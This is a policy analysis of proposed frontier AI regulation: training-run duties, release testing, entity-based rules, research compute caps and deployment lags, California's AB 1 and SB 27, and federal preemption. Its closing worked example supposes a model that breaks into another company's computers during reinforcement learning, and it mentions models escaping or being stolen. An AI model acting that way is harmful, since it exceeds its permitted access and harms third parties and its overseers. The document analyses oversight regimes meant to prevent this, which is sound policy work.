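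Whether legal duties are worth their cost depends partly on the harm they would prevent. Shavit cites an estimate that the NotPetya computer worm caused $10 billion of damage in 2017. If duties cost all developers together $100 million a year, they would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of one such attack by one percentage point. A limit that cost society $10 billion a year in delayed benefits would have to prevent one such attack every year, so its supporters need to show a serious risk of something much worse than NotPetya.

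### Four requirements and the premises behind them

"Duties during training" can mean a short form or a ban. The table shows how much each of four requirements depends on the premises.

| Requirement | Skills form in training | Harm before release | Danger recognizable in time | Runs verifiable | Worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a regulator of large runs | Not essential | Yes | No | Enough to find undeclared runs | Easy to show |
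| Test at set points | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the skill exists | Enough to check the tests | Depends on the tests |
| Get a license before training | Yes | Yes | Partly, before the run starts | Enough to find unlicensed runs | Harder to show |
| Stay below a cap | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a strong case for general caution | Wherever rivals can train | Hardest to show |

**Notification** requires the least agreement. Someone who thinks nobody can predict dangerous skills may want the government to know about large training runs for that reason. In 2023, Toner and Fist considered a registry ready to introduce. Developers would use it to report a model's training compute, basic facts about its data and design, its test results and their security practices.

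Without such a duty, regulators must already know which company to ask before they can demand information. Kwon and Casper found this problem in a proposed federal law that would let the government demand a developer's code and weights. New York's register will solve part of it by identifying the developers, but not the models they use internally. A notice for each large training run would fill that gap, though it would not by itself prevent a model from being stolen or escaping.

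**Testing at set points** also requires tests that work. Toner and Fist thought it was too early to make tests mandatory because experts had not agreed on a standard set and agencies lacked the staff to judge the results. They suggested that developers first report the tests they already run, and that regulators could gradually turn those tests into requirements.

California may move faster. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes AB 1, a bill introduced in December 2026 that would make developers assess severe threats before they use a model internally. Evaluators assigned by the state would provide independent oversight, and the state's emergency office could order a developer to suspend a model's training. The advantage of an emergency order over a license is that officials can wait for evidence from the training run, although that evidence may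 come too late.

OpenAI's Lehane argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Congress may settle the matter. A draft federal bill, which nobody has formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

**Licensing** requires a decision about a model that does not yet exist. Shavit suggests that a government could approve a training run subject to conditions, such as better protection against theft or more access for auditors. This reduces the need for forecasts, since officials can ask whether the developer is ready for a range of outcomes. But they still need some idea of how bad those outcomes could be to judge how much security is enough. A slow or overcautious agency would also delay harmless models, and established companies would probably cope with the process better than new ones.

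**A cap** stops every developer at a fixed level, however good their safeguards. SB 27, another California bill from December 2026, comes close to a cap. It would let the state limit the compute that developers spend on frontier AI research and delay the internal use of models that automate such research. It would also require a form of notification, in which developers submit monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute between research, safety and customers.

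The difficulty is choosing where to set the limit. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect proof that a developer stayed below a limit on operations does not show that the limit makes anyone safer. Supporters could answer, as Larsen and colleagues do for a limit on loss, that present safeguards are inadequate for the next models, so nobody needs to know exactly where the danger begins. This answer replaces a forecast about one skill with a broader judgment that the next models are too risky to build, and the judgment has to be strong enough to justify losing their benefits.

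A cap also depends more than the other requirements on what other countries do. If open models are three to six months behind the frontier, a country that capped only its own developers would hold the frontier back for about that long before developers elsewhere caught up, unless they accepted the same limit.

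## Regulating release, use, companies or research instead

Someone who doubts the case for legal duties during training may still want AI regulated in another way. A law could cover a model's public release, its use for risky purposes, or everything a large developer does. A newer idea is to limit the research that makes each model better than the last. American bills from 2026 mix these approaches, and whether a state may regulate AI could depend on which ones it chooses.

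### Testing the finished system

Supporters of release rules want regulators to test the system the public will get. Companies mostly add refusals, tools and filters on users' requests late in development, and each changes what a user can make the system do. ZGCM-1's score on competition mathematics doubled during mid-training, so a test at the end of pretraining would have measured a model that the public was never going to use. Release is also a clear event, so the regulator does not have to choose among dozens of checkpoints. Companies also don't have to pay to test models they abandon before release.

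The value of testing a model before release depends on what happens if it fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, must evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one without a completed evaluation if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could finish two evaluations a month while developers submitted three, about a third of new models would reach the public this way. A Senate draft would give the government more power. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators want the government to have the authority to stop unsafe models and AI companies to have a duty of care.

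Even a strict release test doesn't restrict how a company uses a model internally, and a slow test could make the problem worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a cycle in which a company uses an unreleased model to develop a more capable one, then uses that model to develop the next. If a regulator delays a model's public release for six months while the company keeps using it, the company could finish its successor before outsiders have seen the original.

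### Regulating uses

The same model can recommend a film or a dose of medicine, but only a mistake about the dose can kill someone. Supporters of use-based rules would therefore regulate the medical product rather than the model. Health regulators already know what a dangerous dosing error looks like and don't need to predict which skills will appear at which scale. A rule about dosing also stays relevant when training gets cheaper, unlike a compute threshold.

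Regulating use works well when a lawful business puts a model to a known purpose. It works badly against thieves, who will ignore rules on using stolen weights, and it misses accidents that happen before anyone has a product. It can also make the wrong company responsible for dealing with flaws. If a thousand businesses build on one flawed model, the developer could fix the flaw once, while each business would have to find it and work around it separately.

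General laws cover some harm that happens before release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, claiming that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A court may therefore examine OpenAI's precautions, but only after the breach has happened.

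### Regulating large developers

Dean Ball had criticized the use of compute thresholds to decide who should have duties. He and Ramakrishnan later argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

Regulating companies would avoid much of the difficulty of counting compute. If a developer's duties cover all its models, nobody has to decide whether fine-tuning counts toward a threshold or how much of a teacher model's compute to assign to its student model. A regulator can identify large developers from their spending. Many of the precautions also concern company practice, such as protecting the network that holds the weights and giving employees a safe way to report problems.

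The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an ambitious version. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk a company's operations will create over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, each company may create a 1% risk of catastrophe per month. With three companies, the combined risk over 17 months would be

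$$1-0.99^{3\times 17} \approx 40\%$$

The group concedes that this is an enormous risk to allow, but chose the figure because it thinks the risk without such a regime could be 75%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A limit on risk would reward a company for choosing safer methods, while a limit on compute would slow careful and careless companies alike. But assessors would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, under pressure from companies that want low estimates. The AI Futures Project also warns that a malicious government could abuse these subjective judgments, for example to punish a company it disliked.

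An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organization whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch is considering such a body. Critics expect the industry to capture it or its rules to stifle companies, but the article argues that careful design can guard against both.

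Any rule limited to large developers will miss a small one that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger company's model. Large developers could also move risky work to smaller partners. And if company size determines who has duties, lawmakers still have to decide whether those duties start before training, before internal use or at release.

### Limiting research on better AI

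Limits on training runs let unused methods accumulate, creating the overhang that Larsen and colleagues described. For that reason, Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that restricting AI research is crucial. He prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for research, followed by a delay before they can use new models for research.

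The AI Futures Project has worked out how a cap might work. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The company could then keep earning money from its existing models.

Safety research is difficult to tell from other research because much work serves both purposes. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of anything they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would then give its discoveries to competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

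A percentage cap on research compute also loosens as a company's total compute grows. Suppose a company uses half its compute for research and a law cuts that share to 5%. If the company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute will be back at the old level in a little over three years. The cap also wouldn't stop good ideas that need few experiments.

Under a delay, or "deployment lag", companies could train a new model and sell access to it, but for a set period they could not use it to help build its successor. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months. If the best models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, a nine-month lag would leave researchers working with a model about 11 points behind the newest one. If progress tripled, the same lag would put them about 34 points behind. The rule's effect therefore grows from small to large as progress speeds up,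 so it would slow development most when AI is accelerating its own development, which is when the group most wants a slowdown.

Amodei has proposed a waiting period that would start at 60 to 90 days and could later become much longer. Patel would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before the company may use it to build the next one (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026). In AdamYedidia's summary of the reasoning (*Dwarkesh on public model release*, 2026), a company that can't trust a model with the public should trust it even less with designing a more powerful model.

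Outsiders now see the leading models late. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points on the company's capability index. That is about a third of the difference between GPT-4o and o1, or roughly four months of frontier progress at the usual pace. Brinton would restrict companies to public models for their own research.

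Mowshowitz fears that Patel's rule would create perverse incentives. For example, a company that could not use its best model for research until after release would have a strong reason to release the model early, even if it could help users attack computer networks. The comparison between the two risks also has an exception when the main danger is misuse by strangers, since a model could then be fairly safe inside a well-run company but dangerous in public.

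*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests a compromise: requiring companies that use a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies too. This would reduce the competitive advantage of automating AI research and let rivals look for faults the developer had missed. But according to the essay, the rule would probably speed up overall progress at first by helping companies that are behind. A regulator would also have to stop companies from charging their rivals absurd prices or serving them a weakened version.

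### What the bills choose

California lawmakers introduced two major frontier AI bills on December 7, 2026. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews both texts, describes AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ operations and treat recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the companies, and the state could issue emergency orders to stop a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. AB 1 would therefore regulate companies as well as several stages of a model's life.

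SB 27 regulates research through two main restrictions, which *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes. Both would start on April 1, 2027. The first caps the share of its compute that a "very large frontier developer" can use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. This category covers companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The second is a deployment lag for models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. During the lag, the company could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the lag.

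Under the bill, California's emergency office could add other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum amount of compute for safety from July 2027. Mowshowitz says the bill could lead to absolute limits on capability. He endorses it, but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have worried too much that the state would apply it poorly or too aggressively.

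Lifland and colleagues also support SB 27, and advised one of the groups sponsoring it, but they identify a large gap. Models below $10^{25}$ FLOP are exempt from the lag, and better training methods may already let a new model of that size outperform the older, larger models that the lag would allow. A company could then do its research with a series of small new models. Startups could also use the large developers' newest models for AI research without delay, and the results might reach those developers.

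Enforcement would also be slow, because independent verification of the developers' monthly compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit the developers before then. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, so companies with many kinds of chips could pick the method that gave the lowest research share. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill might gain about a year, but they call even that quite optimistic.

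Other bills would stop some development outright. Mowshowitz mentions a California moratorium, SB 11, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the state Senate's package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason argues that the ban would also criminalize AI that already exists. A ban based on traits doesn't require measuring compute, but someone has to recognize the traits, ideally before training produces them.

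The draft Great American AI Act is milder. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most businesses that deploy AI would fall outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

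### Which government may act

The draft's largest effect might be on the states. It would bar them for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a federal override of state law known as preemption. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes the draft as a bipartisan House proposal that would also write existing federal programs into law.

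Under preemption, whether a state can enforce a rule depends on the stage the rule regulates. A state rule about how employers use chatbots to screen job applicants concerns use, so it would probably survive. SB 27's cap on research compute plainly targets development and probably would not. The bill's deployment lag is harder to classify because it restricts how a company uses a finished model, but only when the company uses it to develop another one. AB 1's requirement to assess a model before internal use raises a similar problem. A state could defend it as a rule about use, while a developer could answer that it regulates development because the company uses the model to build the next one.

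Bonta's lawsuit might have a stronger legal basis if it relies on laws that apply to every business, since Newsweek describes the draft as overriding laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In that case, a state that lost its power to regulate training could still sue after an accident, but it could not require precautions that might have prevented it.

Lawmakers have a reason to treat development and use differently. People use AI in every state, and each state has an interest in protecting its residents. Training happens in few places but affects the whole country, so a strict California rule could in practice set national policy without a vote in Congress. That is a good argument for a federal law, but a poor one for suspending state rules before federal rules of similar strength exist. Three years is also a long time to people who expect very fast progress. One of the forecasters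 behind *Analyzing SB 27* sees a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027.

The European Union faces a similar limit, since its AI Act may not cover a model that a company never puts on the European market.

None of these bills is law. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and California's legislature starts work in earnest the next day. California's governor-elect is Xavier Becerra, so Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a poor guide to what will happen to the new bills.

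### One model under all the rules

Caputo (2025) warned that rules built around pretraining would weaken if progress moved to other stages. Pretraining has advanced quickly since then, but a developer can still build a strong model with little of it. A company could, for example, use $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pretraining over 40 days, then $3 \times 10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning over the next 120. From day 160, it could use the model to automate its own AI research and never release it.

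The total is $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ a day, so the total passes $10^{25}$ on day 60. The table assumes that the company spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and has already trained larger models. It also assumes that every proposal has taken effect in its present form, and that AB 1 and SB 27 count reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does.

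| Rule | Does it cover the model? | When it first applies |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining compute or loss | No, if set near today's frontier | Never |
| Government test before public release | No | Never |
| Rules for particular uses, such as medicine | No | Never, though general laws could apply after an accident |
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, the total is below $10^{26}$ | Never |
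| EU AI Act | Disputed, because nobody sells the model | Within two weeks of the company learning that it will pass $10^{25}$, possibly before day 1 |
| Duties on everything a large developer does | Yes | Before day 1 |
| AB 1 | Yes | Risk assessment by day 160; inside evaluators may see it earlier |
| SB 27's cap on research compute | Yes | Day 1 or day 60, depending on how the state treats an unfinished model |
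| SB 27's deployment lag | Yes | Day 160 |
| Patel's public release rule | Yes | Day 160, and the company may not use it to build a successor |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Depends on the model's traits and the scope of the pause | Possibly before day 1 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Probably, through duties on large developers | Unclear; it could also block AB 1 and SB 27 |

The timing matters if, say, the model breaks into another company's computers on day 100, during reinforcement learning. The deployment lag and Patel's rule would not yet apply, and AB 1's risk assessment might be almost two months away. Evaluators inside the company might notice suspicious behavior before the break-in, and an emergency order could then stop training. The research cap would already apply, but it limits how much compute the company uses and doesn't secure the test environment. A general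 duty to secure and monitor models under development would address this accident most directly.

The company could also trim reinforcement learning to $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would bring the total to $9 \times 10^{24}$. AB 1's model threshold and SB 27's lag would then no longer cover the model. The model might be weaker, but better training methods could make up the difference. Duties on the whole company would still apply, as would Patel's rule, which has no compute threshold.

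Updates would create a different problem, because SB 27's lag restarts whenever the model's weights change. With a 90-day lag, the company could start using a model last changed on day 160 for research on day 250, but if it fine-tuned the model on day 200, it would have to wait until day 290. A company that updates its models every day would have to freeze a copy and wait 90 days before using it for research. Evaluators could test that fixed copy during the wait, while the company's newest version kept changing.
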